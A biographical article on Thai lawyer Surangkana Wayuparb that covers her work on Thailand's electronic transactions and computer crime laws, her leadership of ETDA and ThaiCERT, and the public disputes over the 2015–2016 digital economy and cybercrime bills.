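# Surangkana Wayuparb: A Professional Biography

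## Legal training and early work on Thailand's internet laws, to 2011

Surangkana Wayuparb (born 1966) is a Thai lawyer who worked for the government on the country's early laws for electronic commerce and computer crime. From 2011 to 2019 she ran the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), the public organisation that promotes and secures online transactions in Thailand. She also sat in the appointed legislature of 2014 to 2019, where she again dealt with Thailand's digital rules.

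### Training and first posts

Surangkana comes from Nakhon Si Thammarat, in southern Thailand. She earned a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in international law, both at Thammasat University, and began her career as a lawyer in private practice.

She then held four public posts before 2011. Profiles list her as head of a project to write information-technology laws at the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre. A speaker biography from her years at ETDA, published by the conference company FST, omits that post but lists the other three. She directed the law department of the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), NECTEC's parent body. She then advised the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology on policy for electronic transactions, and the Electronic Transactions Commission, a supervisory board, on law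 and information security.

FST gives no dates for any of this, but the institutions' starting dates narrow the range. NSTDA opened in 1992. The Commission could not have met before April 2002, when the law creating it took effect, and the ministry dates from October of that year. Both advisory posts therefore fall between 2002 and 2011. The law project was under way by April 1999. Because NECTEC is part of NSTDA, her work there may have overlapped with her time as director of the law department.

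### The law project at NECTEC

NECTEC was a much larger and older institution than the law project, though some short accounts of Surangkana treat it as the project's name. According to *30 Years of NECTEC* (คัมภีรานนท์ and เนื้อทอง, 2016), the government founded the centre on 16 September 1986 as a project within the science ministry, mainly to give research grants to universities. A 1991 law created NSTDA as an independent agency and placed three national research centres under it, including NECTEC. NECTEC then built its own laboratories, and its staff worked on machine translation, Thai speech software and the country's first large internet network.

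In 1992 the government formed a national committee to recommend information-technology policy. NECTEC took on a second role as the committee's secretariat, which led it into legal drafting. The law project was based in the secretariat office, a policy unit run by engineers and separate from the justice ministry and the Council of State, the government's legal advisory body.

Thailand had about 30 internet users in 1991 and about 70,000 in 1995, the year its first commercial provider opened. The customs and revenue departments were starting to accept forms through electronic data interchange, in which one organisation's computer sends documents to another's in an agreed format. Thaweesak Koanantakool, then NECTEC's director, counted legal policy among the most controversial factors in the success of electronic commerce, alongside taxation, telecommunications and information security (Koanantakool,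 in *The Roles of The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center*).

Thai law was written for paper documents. Under section 456 of the civil code, as reproduced in *The Civil and Commercial Law Code of Thailand*, a seller who wants a court to enforce a sale of goods worth 20,000 baht or more (the present threshold) needs written evidence signed by the party who owes the obligation, unless that party has paid a deposit or part of the debt. Nobody had settled whether an email counted as "written" or what it would mean to sign one, so two companies could trade electronically for years and find out only in a lawsuit that they had no enforceable contract.

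Thai accounts of the project usually list six bills:

- electronic transactions
- electronic signatures
- computer crime
- protection of personal data
- electronic transfer of funds
- wider and fairer access to information infrastructure

The first two were the furthest along. In April 1999 the project printed draft research reports on electronic commerce law and digital signature law, both by Kritsana Changklom. Tech Wire Asia's *(Trying to) Make sense of Thai internet laws* summarises a column by the Bangkok Post journalist Don Sambandaraksa, who argued that the drafters had designed the computer crime and data protection laws as a pair, and that much of the later anger at the computer crime law was about the missing privacy law. Thailand did not pass a general data protection law until 2019.

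### The Electronic Transactions Act of 2001

An undated early draft, titled *The Electronic Commerce Act*, covered data messages in "any commercial activities", including those involving the government. The final law has a broader name and covers all civil and commercial transactions, with a separate chapter for dealings with state agencies. It also covers electronic signatures, so one Act replaced two of the planned bills.

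A Senate committee made substantive changes to the bill. The cabinet accepted them on 4 September 2001 and sent them to the coordinating committee of the House of Representatives, according to NECTEC's record of the decision, *มติครม. วันที่ 4 ก.ย. 2544* (2001). The King signed the Act on 2 December, and it took effect in April 2002.

The *Electronic Transactions Act B.E. 2544 (2001)*, in ETDA's translation, sets out the basic rule that nobody may deny information legal force solely because it is in the form of a "data message". That term covers anything a person creates, sends, receives or stores electronically, including by telex or fax. Most of the provisions that follow turn this rule into tests that a judge can apply.

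When another law requires a written document, an electronic record is enough if people can open it and refer to it later without any change in its meaning (section 8). When a law requires the original, there must also be a reliable way to show that the information has stayed complete and unaltered since it reached its final form (section 10).

Section 9 sets two conditions for a signature. The method must identify the signer and show that the signer approved the content as his or her own. It must also be reliable enough for its purpose, given the circumstances or what the parties agreed. The section does not require any particular technology, which left room for new methods but gave cautious businesses little idea of what would satisfy a court.

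Section 26 offers more certainty by setting conditions under which a signature counts as reliable. The data used to make the signature must belong to the signer alone and have been under the signer's sole control at the time, and any later change to the signature must be detectable. If the signature is also meant to guarantee the text, later changes to the text must be detectable too. These conditions describe a cryptographic signature fairly closely, though the term does not appear in the Act. A signature that does not meet them can still be valid, but its user has to prove that it was reliable.

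Suppose a hotel manager in Chiang Mai emails a Bangkok supplier, offering to buy furniture for 500,000 baht, and types her name at the end. The supplier accepts by email, but a week later the hotel refuses to pay.

The two emails can form a contract, because section 13 allows both an offer and an acceptance to take electronic form. The price is above the civil code's threshold, so the supplier needs written evidence with the hotel's signature. A saved copy of the manager's email meets the writing requirement, but her typed name is less certain to count as a signature. It identifies her and suggests that she approved the order, but anyone can type a name, and a court would have to ask whether such a simple method was appropriate for half a million baht. Years of orders placed in the same way would help the supplier, as would an earlier agreement to treat such emails as signed. A signature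 that met the requirements of section 26 would put the supplier in a much stronger position.

The hotel might reply that a clerk sent the message from the manager's account without permission. Under Section 16, the supplier may still treat the message as the hotel's if the sender had access to the hotel's usual method of identifying itself through a relationship with the hotel, such as employment. This does not apply if the supplier knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the message was not genuine.

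Timing can also matter, for instance if the hotel says it withdrew the offer first. An email counts as sent once it enters a system outside the sender's control, and as received once it enters the recipient's system. If the hotel had named one address for orders and the supplier wrote to another, the email would count as received only when the hotel retrieved it (sections 22 and 23). The judge cannot exclude the emails merely because they are electronic, but has to weigh how reliably each side created, stored and transmitted them (section 11).

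Printing the order, signing it in ink and emailing a scan raises a different question. *Understanding Signing Documents Electronically* (2012), a law-firm column in the Bangkok Post, reported that clients who asked about electronic signatures often meant this, which it called "something altogether different". A decade after the Act took effect, then, some businesses were still unsure of its basic terms.

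### The Electronic Transactions Commission

The Act also created the Electronic Transactions Commission, chaired by the science minister, to oversee the new system. The cabinet chose twelve further members, two from each of six fields: finance, electronic commerce, law, computer science, science or engineering, and social science. One of each pair had to come from the private sector. NECTEC's director was a member of the commission and its secretary, and NECTEC supplied the staff.

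The Commission advised the cabinet on policy, recommended decrees to the minister and issued rules on electronic signatures. It also supervised companies that sold services for electronic transactions, such as certificates confirming who holds a signature. Anyone could enter that business by default, but where there was a risk to financial stability or to the public, the government could by decree require a company to notify officials, register or obtain a licence. The Commission could fine a licensed company up to two million baht for breaking the rules, and revoke its licence if it persisted.

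### The Computer Crime Act of 2007

The computer crime bill took much longer and became law under a military-appointed government. On 15 November 2006, two months after a coup, the appointed National Legislative Assembly approved it in principle and gave a committee seven days to examine it. (Surangkana joined a later assembly of the same name in 2014.) The Southeast Asian Press Alliance, a press-freedom group, objected that lawmakers working under martial law would push the bill through without proper scrutiny, and that parts of it could curtail free expression online (SEAPA). The assembly passed the bill in May 2007, by 119 votes to 1 according to Asia Sentinel's *Thailand Gets 'Net-Tough* (2007).

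Much of the Act deals with attacks on computers and data. In the Office of the Council of State's translation, *Act on Commission of Offences Relating to Computer, B.E. 2550 (2007)*, breaking into a protected computer system carries up to six months in prison, breaking into protected data up to two years, and intercepting private transmissions up to three years. Damaging someone's data or disabling their system carries up to five years, with much heavier terms if the attack threatens national security or public services, and ten to twenty years if such an attack causes a death. Distributing programs made for these purposes is also an offence.

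The disputed part was section 14, which made the law cover speech as well as hacking, in terms vague enough to leave website owners unsure what was illegal. It set a penalty of up to five years for putting false data into a computer system in a way likely to harm another person or the public, damage national security or "stir up public agitation". It also covered obscene material open to the public and any content that already broke the criminal code's provisions on national security or terrorism. The same penalty applied to people who knowingly forwarded such material and to service providers that intentionally supported or consented to the offence on systems under their control.

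If officials had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, they could summon people for questioning and obtain customers' details and "traffic data" from service providers without a court order. Traffic data showed where a communication came from, where it went and when. Officials needed a court order to copy or inspect data, compel decryption or seize equipment. Blocking a website required both the minister's approval and a court order. Providers had to keep traffic data for at least 90 days, or for up to a year if an official ordered it in a particular case, and could be fined up to 500,000 baht if they failed to do so.

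These court orders were a real check, and officials who leaked what they collected could go to prison. But the Asian Human Rights Commission, in a commentary carried by the news site Prachatai, called the Act a "deliberately unintelligible document passed off as law" and doubted that the government was able to control what passed through the country's computers.

### How much of this was her work

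Later profiles describe Surangkana as instrumental in both laws. The official texts do not list their drafters, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute this. Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra countersigned the 2001 Act, and General Surayud Chulanont, his successor after the coup, countersigned the 2007 Act.

Her credit for the Electronic Transactions Act rests on the profiles that name her as head of the NECTEC project. The claim is plausible, because the project did work on this subject and FST lists her in a post at NSTDA, the right organisation. But FST does not credit her with drafting the 2001 Act, and the two surviving report titles from 1999 are Kritsana's. This does not count against her, since a project head may well direct research that others write up, but it does suggest a team effort.

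The evidence that she helped write the 2007 Act is weaker. In April 2013, as head of ETDA, she began a public process to revise the law and spoke of people's concern about the balance between free speech and official authority (The Nation's *Cyber-crime law being revised* (2013)). The Nation's *More concern over Computer Crimes Act* names her as a member of the team drafting a replacement. Neither report shows that she helped write the original, and a profile's general praise is not sufficient grounds for holding her personally responsible for section 14.

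### Why a separate agency

The Commission had broad duties but depended on a research centre, NECTEC, for its staff. The Office of the Council of State's updated text of the *Electronic Transactions Act, B.E. 2544 (2001)* includes a 2008 amendment that moved the secretariat from NECTEC to a new office in the technology ministry. The amendment also made the minister of information and communication technology chairman in place of the science minister.

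That gave the Commission dedicated staff, but they worked within an ordinary government department. NECTEC had struggled with the same arrangement in its early years. คัมภีรานนท์ and เนื้อทอง describe how civil-service status gave skilled researchers little incentive to join and slowed research funding. The remedy then was an independent agency. A Thai public organisation has similar freedom over hiring and budgets, and the Commission needed people who could set technical standards and judge the security of commercial systems. This was probably the main reason the government created ETDA in 2011, with Surangkana as its first head.

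## Running the Electronic Transactions Development Agency, 2011 to 2019

ETDA began work in 2011 under a royal decree, as a public organisation attached to the technology ministry and later to its successor, the digital ministry. Its job was to persuade companies and government offices to trade, pay and file documents online, and to make doing so reasonably safe. Surangkana stayed as executive director until the end of 2019.

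### Mandate and chain of command

In April 2019, during Surangkana's last year at ETDA, the legislature replaced the decree with a statute, the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)* (ETDA's own translation). The Act gives the fullest statement of ETDA's duties, which are to recommend technical standards, check whether systems meet them, train people, supervise companies that sell services for electronic transactions, and do the administrative work of the Electronic Transactions Commission. According to an official note attached to the Act, the earlier ETDA had a duty to promote electronic transactions "only for particular agencies", so its formal remit was narrower for most of Surangkana's tenure than this list suggests.

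Promotion and supervision can conflict. An agency that wants more companies to offer electronic signatures has some reason to be lenient with those that already do.

ETDA is neither a government department nor a state enterprise. It receives an annual grant, keeps the fees it earns instead of passing them to the finance ministry, and can borrow officials from other state bodies. It is exempt from labour protection law but must pay staff at least what that law requires. The Auditor General, or an auditor that office approves, examines its accounts every year.

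The executive director answers to a ten-member supervisory board. The minister appoints the chair and six other members. The remaining seats go to the ministry's most senior civil servant, a Budget Bureau representative and the executive director. When the post of director falls vacant, a selection committee proposes up to three names and the board chooses one for a four-year term, with a limit of two terms in a row. Candidates may not hold political office or have a stake in a business related to the agency. The board reviews the director's work each year and can dismiss a director who fails the review.

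The minister can demand reports and stop any activity that conflicts with ETDA's duties or with government policy. But if the director disobeys, the minister has to take the matter to the board. This gives the director some independence from the minister, though less when the minister has picked most of the board.

These are the 2019 rules, but Surangkana took office under the older decree. The Act kept the serving director in place until the board made a new appointment. FST describes her administration as two terms over six years, so she would have been in her second term in about 2017. If the decree also set four-year terms, the second would have ended in 2019, the year she left.

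Under the Act, the director manages the staff and represents the agency, while the board approves its work plans and budget. Crediting Surangkana personally with a programme that ETDA launched in these years therefore requires further evidence, such as a document she signed or a dated report of what she said.

### ThaiCERT

ThaiCERT, the Thailand Computer Emergency Response Team, started at NECTEC in 2000, before ETDA existed, and moved to the new agency after 2011. It was still building up its skills in 2012. *CSIRT Trainings for ThaiCERT and LaoCERT* (Sasaki, 2012) describes how two ThaiCERT engineers went to Tokyo that September to train with Japan's response team. They practised handling incidents, analysing malicious software and using a shared system that monitors network traffic across the Asia-Pacific region.

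ThaiCERT's *Statistics and status of incidents of government websites*, a set of slides with 2014 figures, outlines how the team handled a report. For example, a bank in Singapore might find a copy of its login page on a Thai college's website, after someone broke into the college's server and put the page there to collect passwords.

The bank emails or telephones ThaiCERT, which operated day and night and accepted reports from abroad when an attack came from Thailand. The bank could also encrypt its email with keys from ThaiCERT's website, according to ITU (2014), a country profile by the United Nations telecommunications agency. ThaiCERT gives the report a ticket number, so that staff can follow the case until it is resolved, and classifies it as fraud, one of its standard categories. It then looks up the college in its contact list and asks the person responsible to remove the page. The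 slides mention a two-day quality standard but do not specify whether this was the time allowed to reply or to fix the problem.

That contact list was important, and the slides end with a request for organisations to register. Even with the right telephone number, ThaiCERT relied on the college to act. In February 2015 Surangkana complained that ETDA could only notify organisations that had been attacked, and that they often ignored the warning or hid the breach. Digital bills from the same period proposed going well beyond notification by giving ETDA's officers search powers.

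#### What the numbers measure

ThaiCERT received 792 incident reports in 2012, according to *National Cybersecurity preparation to deal with Cyber Attacks*, a presentation by Mitrpant, one of Surangkana's senior staff. In the first eleven months of 2014 it received 3,616. Malicious code, such as viruses and worms, accounted for 1,550 (43%), fraud, including phishing, for 945 (26%), and attempts to break into systems for 643 (18%). The rest fell into smaller categories.

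That is more than a fourfold increase in two years, but attacks on Thailand may not have increased as much. People report more incidents to a response team once they have heard of it, and ThaiCERT was expanding and advertising its services throughout this period.

ThaiCERT also received automatic feeds of suspicious internet addresses, which flagged about 4.9 million separate Thai addresses between January and November 2014. Some 2.7 million showed signs of belonging to a botnet, a network of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. Another 2.2 million were open DNS resolvers, badly configured servers that attackers can use to amplify attacks on others. Only 569 addresses appeared in the feeds for phishing, even though fraud was the second most common subject of direct reports. The feeds and direct reports capture different problems, and neither measures total harm well.

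The press sometimes confused internet addresses with computers. Bangkok Post's *Country No 3 for cyberattacks* reported that ThaiCERT had found botnet infections on at least 3 million computers out of 8 million. But Mitrpant had earlier put the number of Thai internet addresses at about 8.6 million, so the newspaper was probably counting addresses too. One laptop can use several addresses over a year, and a hundred office computers can share a single address, so the figure does not show that more than a third of Thailand's computers were infected.

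The data on website defacement, in which an intruder replaces a site's pages, were clearer and fairly embarrassing for the state. ThaiCERT counted 1,400 cases in Thailand in the same eleven months, and 65% of them involved government sites. Thai sites made up 44.9% of all government defacements in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), slightly more than Indonesia's 42.4%. The defaced sites belonged to some of the same offices that ETDA wanted the public to deal with online. Each office was responsible for its own servers, so the defacements were not simply ETDA's failure, but they do suggest that notification had limited effect.

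#### Warnings and coordination

ThaiCERT could do more for the general public, who needed advice more than enforcement. A 2015 collection of its alerts by วายุภาพ, มิตรพันธ์ and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Threats 2014*, shows what this involved. (The first name is Wayuparb in Thai script: Surangkana heads the list of compilers and signed the preface.)

In January 2014 a researcher in Algeria revealed a flaw in a TP-Link home router. Anyone could download the router's settings file without logging in and recover the administrator's password from it. An attacker could then change the settings so that typing Gmail's address led to a fake page. ThaiCERT published a warning five days later. It identified ten more TP-Link models with the same weakness and wrote to the manufacturer, which had not replied when the warning went out. In the meantime, ThaiCERT explained two ways to block outside access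 to the router and set up a web page where people could test their own routers.

Other alerts covered fake banking apps and thieves who took over accounts on the messaging service LINE and asked the victims' friends for gift cards. In her preface, Surangkana wrote that warnings about fake bank websites had spread quickly because Twitter users passed them on. She also described training people in cybersecurity as one of ThaiCERT's important proactive roles. The preface is good evidence of her priorities for the team, though the book also credits more than a dozen of her colleagues.

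ETDA also gained a role in national policy. In 2012 the prime minister set up a national cybersecurity committee and made ETDA its secretary, with the task of drafting a policy framework. Mitrpant listed the lack of a "center of command" among the reasons the country needed one. Japan later committed US$5 million to a four-year programme of cybersecurity training for ASEAN, and the digital ministry chose ETDA to run it, according to Bangkok Post's *Telmin picks Thailand as hub for Asean cybersecurity training*. The minister cited ThaiCERT's monitoring service for state agencies as proof that ETDA had the structure to do the job. Because his ministry made the decision, it is better evidence of ETDA's standing than of any choice Surangkana made.

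#### The transfer in August 2021

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provided for ThaiCERT to move to a new body, the National Cyber Security Agency (NCSA). The NCSA opened in January 2021 and took over the team that August, more than a year and a half after Surangkana left ETDA. OpenGov Asia's *Thailand Proposes Additional Regulations to Boost Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that the new national team had five people, in an agency of about 60 that hoped eventually to employ 480. The NCSA had a budget of 40 million baht in its first year. In its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), its secretary-general wrote that it was still short of money after two years.

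The team has kept its name and now says its authority includes containing incidents as well as receiving and coordinating reports. ThaiCERT recorded 3,502 incidents from January to October 2026, close to the total for the first eleven months of 2014. Malicious code has fallen to about 4% of cases, and attempted intrusions are now the largest group at 36%. Twenty sector teams, including those for banks, hospitals and energy companies, now work alongside ThaiCERT, so the similar totals do not mean that Thailand faces the same level of attack as it did in 2014.

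### Public key infrastructure

ETDA also ran the national root authority, which sits at the top of Thailand's system for checking electronic signatures. For example, the hotel manager who ordered furniture for 500,000 baht by email might this time sign the order with a digital signature.

She first needs a key pair, which is two very large, mathematically linked numbers. She keeps the private key secret, often on a small device that only she can unlock, and lets anyone have the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check what she signed with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

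When she signs, her software computes a short code from the text of the order. Changing even one character of the text changes the code. The software then combines the code with her private key to produce the signature. The supplier's software recalculates the code from the order it received and uses her public key to check the signature against it. If somebody has changed the price to 50,000 baht on the way, the check fails.

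So far the supplier knows only that the holder of a certain key signed the order. An impostor could make a key pair and attach the manager's name to it. A certification authority therefore checks the manager's identity and issues a certificate, a file that ties her name to her public key. The authority signs that file with its own private key.

An impostor could also invent a certification authority, so the supplier needs a way to check the authority too. The national root authority provides this by signing the certificates of the authorities below it. The supplier's software needs to trust only the root's public key, and can follow the signatures from the root to the authority to the manager.

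This largely meets the conditions for a reliable signature in section 26 of the Electronic Transactions Act, since the manager alone controls the key and any later change is detectable. The signature cannot prove that she was at the keyboard. If she loses the device or leaves her job at the hotel, she or her employer has to tell the certification authority, which then cancels the certificate. The supplier has to check for cancellations. The arrangement also concentrates risk in the root authority, because a thief with its private key could create certification authorities that every Thai system would accept.

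A supplier in another country may have no reason to trust the Thai root, which is one reason certifying bodies try to agree on standards across borders. FST lists Surangkana as chairperson of the Asia PKI Consortium, a regional group that works on this technology, and as president of the Thailand PKI Association, which promotes its use at home. It describes both posts as current, so she held them in about 2017. The biography does not give their start dates or describe her work in them. As head of the agency with the national root, she was an obvious candidate for both.

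The market for certificates has remained small. TKC, a Thai company that sells them, cites an ETDA survey that valued it at just over 140 million baht in 2024, five years after she left. That is modest for a country with tens of millions of internet users, even though TKC has an interest in describing a growing market. Many everyday transactions do not need a certificate because the 2001 Act also accepts simpler methods.

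### Invoices, identity and payments

An e-Tax invoice is a tax invoice that a seller issues as a data file instead of on paper. It carries a digital signature or a time stamp so that the buyer and the Revenue Department can tell if anyone has changed it. A company that sends thousands of invoices a month saves on printing and storage, and its customers' accounting software can read the files directly. Electronic identity, or e-ID, is used at an earlier step to let people prove who they are online, for example to open an account without taking an identity card to a branch.

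According to her FST conference biography, Surangkana was leading both initiatives for the government's digital programme. This claim is more specific than most in her profiles, but speakers commonly supply such biographies themselves, and this one gives no user numbers. ETDA could not have delivered either project alone, because the Revenue Department decides which invoices count for tax, and an electronic identity is of little use until banks and government offices agree to accept it.

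The National Payment Message Standard set out a common format for payment instructions. Before it, a company with accounts at three banks might have had to prepare its instructions in three different formats. Under the standard, the company's software could produce a single kind of file, which a bank could process without anyone retyping the details. FST credits ETDA in general terms with publishing standards that let systems within an industry work together. It does not attribute any particular standard to Surangkana, and technical committees usually do this kind of work.

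### Surveys and start-ups

ETDA also surveyed electronic commerce and how Thais used the internet. Officials and businesses could use the surveys to follow the growth of online trade, but the totals depend heavily on what a survey includes. Mitrpant divided online trading into 56% electronic commerce and 44% electronic auctions. On that split, including auctions would make the total almost 80% higher.

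In her last year, ETDA undertook two projects for small businesses. Early in 2019 it opened an e-commerce park for sole traders at Srinakharinwirot University in central Bangkok. In September it announced an open workspace for digital start-ups on the seventh floor of True Digital Park, a Bangkok technology complex, with an official opening on 13 November. The Nation's *ETDA to help incubate local Unicorns with open working space* gives its size as 95.5 square metres. Trade associations for financial technology, blockchain and digital commerce were to contribute money and advice.

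Surangkana hoped the space would help start-ups through their early funding rounds until they became "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars. She told The Nation that Thai start-ups were still failing to meet basic business requirements and "need coaching, probably from local private associations".

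## The digital economy bills and her seat in the legislature, 2014 to 2019

While she ran ETDA, Surangkana also sat in the National Legislative Assembly (NLA), which the junta appointed after the coup of May 2014. The first 200 members included 105 serving or retired military officers and only 12 women, according to Bangkok Post's *Meet our new lawmakers* (2014). In late September the junta picked 28 more, 17 of them officers, as Khaosod English reported in *Junta Appoints More Military Men To NLA* (2014). FST Media dates Surangkana's membership from September 2014, so she was probably one of those 28. According to one profile, she served on a committee for information technology and health care.

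She therefore headed the agency that drafted the government's digital bills while sitting in the body that would vote on them. The assembly passed the computer crime amendment unanimously in December 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand*. It passed the Cybersecurity Act in February 2019 by 133 votes to none, with 16 abstentions, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *Thailand's Cyber Security Bill Passed* (2019). Surangkana cannot have voted against either bill, but these totals do not show whether she voted in favour, abstained or was absent.

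Her two posts do not seem to have caused much controversy. The critics quoted in newspapers in early 2015 objected to the powers in the bills and the closed process officials had used to draft them, not to her seat. The head of a state agency may not have stood out in an assembly with so many military officers.

### The ten bills

The cabinet approved two of the bills on 16 December 2014 and eight more in the first week of January 2015. Much of the package reorganised government bodies. According to Bangkok Post, it set up a national digital commission under the prime minister, restructured the technology ministry, and created a development fund and a new body to promote digital projects. It also revised ETDA's duties, so ETDA was helping to draft provisions about its own role.

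Another bill would let the digital commission decide which radio frequencies to reserve for security or public use. The existing broadcasting and telecommunications regulator would manage only commercial frequencies and pay half its licence fees into the new fund. The remaining bills dealt with electronic transactions, computer crime, cybersecurity and personal data.

Surangkana described the remaining legislative steps at a public forum at ETDA's office in January 2015. The Council of State would review each bill in four rounds and return it to the cabinet, which would approve it a second time and send it to the NLA. She expected all ten to become law by the end of the year, but the two disputed bills on cybersecurity and personal data did not pass until 2019.

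The Bangkok Post called her the "architect" of the package. Maj Gen Pichet Kongsri, a member of one of the government's digital economy working groups, indirectly supported that description when he said that ministers had not helped draft the bills and had approved them only in principle. He may also have wanted to distance the cabinet from unpopular bills.

### Section 35

Section 35 of the cybersecurity bill caused the most trouble. It would have let officials under a new national cybersecurity committee obtain people's mail, telegrams, telephone calls, faxes and computer communications. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *IT Law Update (Part 1)* (2015), read the section as allowing this for cybersecurity, while newspapers usually said it was for national security. The section did not mention a court order, and the cabinet would write the rules for access later.

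An official could have used the new law to get a suspect's emails without the court order that the Computer Crime Act required.

Tilleke & Gibbins took a milder view than most. They pointed out that state agencies could already access the content of communications under various other laws, so Section 35 would not add much, and that the bill restricted what officials could disclose. This is a fair correction to the idea that the section would have created state surveillance from nothing, but it is less persuasive as a reason to omit judicial approval.

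Poramate Minsiri, founder of the website kapook.com, asked in the Bangkok Post's *Rights advocates slam cyber draft laws* how companies could keep transactions secret from competitors if any officer the minister chose could look at them. He also thought foreign investors would dislike a law that allowed wiretapping without a court order.

The government was divided too. Sutthichai Pokai-udom, an adviser to the deputy prime minister in charge of the digital economy, said his team had asked the drafters to add a court-order requirement. At the January forum, Surangkana promised to add one. She conceded that the draft would give the government excessive power and told the audience, "We admit our mistakes, particularly Section 35," the Bangkok Post reported.

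The package also proposed legal immunity for ETDA's own officers, along with the search powers that ThaiCERT lacked.

### The critics and her replies

Sarinee Achavanuntakul, co-founder of the internet-freedom group Thai Netizen Network, agreed that the digital economy needed new laws but wanted the public to take part in making them. A petition against the bills drew more than 20,000 signatures. Surangkana explained that her team had rushed to draft all ten bills so that they could take effect before the next general election. The junta was then promising an election by late 2015 but did not hold one until March 2019.

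Paiboon Amonpinyokeat, a specialist in computer law, objected to the search powers and complained that the latest computer crime draft had dropped an exception for media reporting. Surangkana replied that officials needed both powers and protection. The case for some new power was reasonable, because hacked organisations often ignored ThaiCERT's warnings. Immunity is harder to defend, because it makes officers less accountable for wrongful searches.

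Somkiat Tangkitvanich, president of the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research centre, criticised the bills more broadly, arguing that a government that wanted a digital economy should first be open. He said the bills would create a large ministry and many well-paid agencies but offered nothing on fair competition for private companies. They would also let officials award frequencies by "selection", which he said could mean a subjective contest and would be less transparent than an auction. In his view, the bills tended to control people and the media instead of teaching digital skills.

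He proposed that the Council of State open its review to groups that disagreed with the bills, and that the NLA consider rival drafts from civil society and give those affected seats on its review committees. Surangkana answered that the long approval process left room for changes and would include public forums, according to The Nation's report, republished by TDRI (2015). That March, the Council of State held a seminar to gather opinions. Somkiat warned there that the laws would bring money and power under government control before anyone had worked out what the digital economy would look like (Bangkok Post (2015)).

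They also disagreed about the word "security". Surangkana said the public had misunderstood it. In the bills, she said, it meant the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems: keeping data from people with no right to see it, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping services running. The military would handle only threats that involved cyber warfare or terrorism. At the ETDA forum, she had also said the cybersecurity bill was designed to deal with hackers, not to regulate content.

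Her definition is the standard one among security engineers, and it may well be what her team intended. But other parts of the package suggested a different meaning. Thai Netizen Network compared two versions of the privacy bill and found that in the cabinet's version, the head of the National Security Council replaced the justice ministry's director for rights and liberties on the privacy committee. The earlier version also drew half of the committee's experts from the private sector, which the cabinet's version changed. If the cabinet made these changes, Pichet's claim that ministers had only approved the drafts in principle is weaker, and it is unfair to blame ETDA for everything in the package.

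Six civil society organisations concluded that the bills were "basically security laws". พัวศิริ (2015), a law lecturer at Bangkok University, described the same fear in *ร่างพระราชบัญญัติเศรษฐกิจดิจิทัล กับการแทรกแซงทางการเมือง*, namely that economic laws had turned into security laws open to political interference.

The heads of two press organisations also criticised the bills at a seminar at the Thai Journalists Association. Chakkrit Permpoon, president of the National Press Council, said the bills gave too much power to a state without enough specialists to use it sensibly. Korkhet Chanthalertlak, president of the News Broadcasting Council, said they would make it harder for the media to do its job. Surangkana told the seminar that trade was moving onto computer networks and needed new rules on transactions, security and privacy. Her good argument for having digital laws did not answer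 either man's objection to these bills.

### The 2016 amendment of the Computer Crime Act

The computer crime bill was the first of the disputed security and privacy bills to reach a vote. The cabinet sent it to the NLA on 26 April 2016, and two days later the assembly approved it in principle by 160 votes to none, according to bact.cc's *Quick notes on Thailand's new cybercrime law amendment (26 Apr 2016 rev)* (2016). Police General Chatchawan Suksomjit chaired the review committee that then worked on the text.

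Under the 2007 Act, officials who wanted to block a website needed the minister's approval and then a court order. The April draft added a Computer Data Screening Committee of five members appointed by the minister, two of them from the private sector. This committee could ask a court to block material that offended public order or morals even if it broke no law.

Surangkana defended the idea in a November interview with Channel NewsAsia. She said that the old procedure gave businesses and non-governmental groups no say in whether there were sufficient grounds to block a site, and that lawmakers wanted "a better, more balanced and systematic mechanism". Her remarks appear in Wongcha-um (2016), *Critics concerned over privacy as Thailand pushes to tighten cybersecurity*, which a Thai news blog later reposted.

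She described the old procedure accurately, and a panel with outside members can catch mistakes that a minister might miss. But the new committee's role in the April draft was to seek the blocking of lawful material, so outsiders gained a say mainly over a kind of censorship that the 2007 Act had not allowed. The court remained a check, though a judge has less guidance when the test is public morals rather than a defined offence.

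Arthit Suriyawongkul of Thai Netizen Network was also concerned about how much the bill left to ministerial orders. He told Channel NewsAsia it was ironic that the state could issue rules limiting freedom more easily than it could pass laws protecting it.

One such order could have affected encrypted websites. When someone opens an encrypted page, the internet provider can see the site's name but not the page's address, so it cannot block one Facebook post without blocking all of Facebook. The April draft let the minister issue further rules on blocking to keep up with changing technology, and an attached document mentioned the need for special tools to deal with encryption. bact.cc warned that the same tools could also be used to monitor private communications. Such monitoring would have been awkward for ETDA, whose work depended on people trusting encrypted connections.

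Rights groups were at least as worried about section 14 of the 2007 Act, which made it an offence to put false data into a computer system. In The Nation's *Fears over Computer Crime Act changes* (2016), Anont Chavalawan of iLaw, a legal advocacy group, explained how people had come to use it against opponents in defamation disputes. Someone who complained about a Facebook post could bring a defamation charge, which carried up to two years in prison, and a computer crime charge, which carried up to five. One woman whose uncle had died during military training faced a case after she wrote online that the officers she held responsible had escaped punishment. In Loei province, by Anont's account, a company offered to drop its lawsuit if villagers stopped blocking its mineral shipments.

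Prosecutions under the Act rose from 6 in 2011 to 71 in 2014, 321 in 2015 and 399 in part of 2016, according to justice ministry figures that FIDH published in *Proposed amendments to computer related crime act fail to address* (2016). The figures cover every kind of computer offence, so they do not by themselves show a crackdown on speech. But iLaw examined 277 criminal cases from July 2007 to December 2014 and found that only 22% concerned conventional computer crimes, such as breaking into systems.

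Before the final vote, Thai Netizen Network and Amnesty International gave the NLA a petition supported by 300,000 internet users (The Nation's *List of 300,000 Internet users submitted to NLA to reconsider computer crime*). The assembly still passed the amendment on 16 December 2016.

The critics had won some changes. The final Act enlarged the screening committee to nine members, with three from private-sector fields such as human rights, the media and information technology. It also excluded criminal defamation from the false-data offence, which addressed Anont's main complaint. But it kept the power to seek the blocking of lawful material, and it extended section 14 to "distorted" data, a word that Sarinee feared people would use against those who scrutinised the authorities.

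The Thai news site Isranews reported that at a university seminar after the vote, the head of the press council said the revisions had improved the section on blocking, while Sarinee still thought parts of section 14 were too vague. The American research group Freedom House was harsher, judging in *Freedom on the Net 2017* (2017) that the amendments had failed to reform the clauses that undermined internet freedom.

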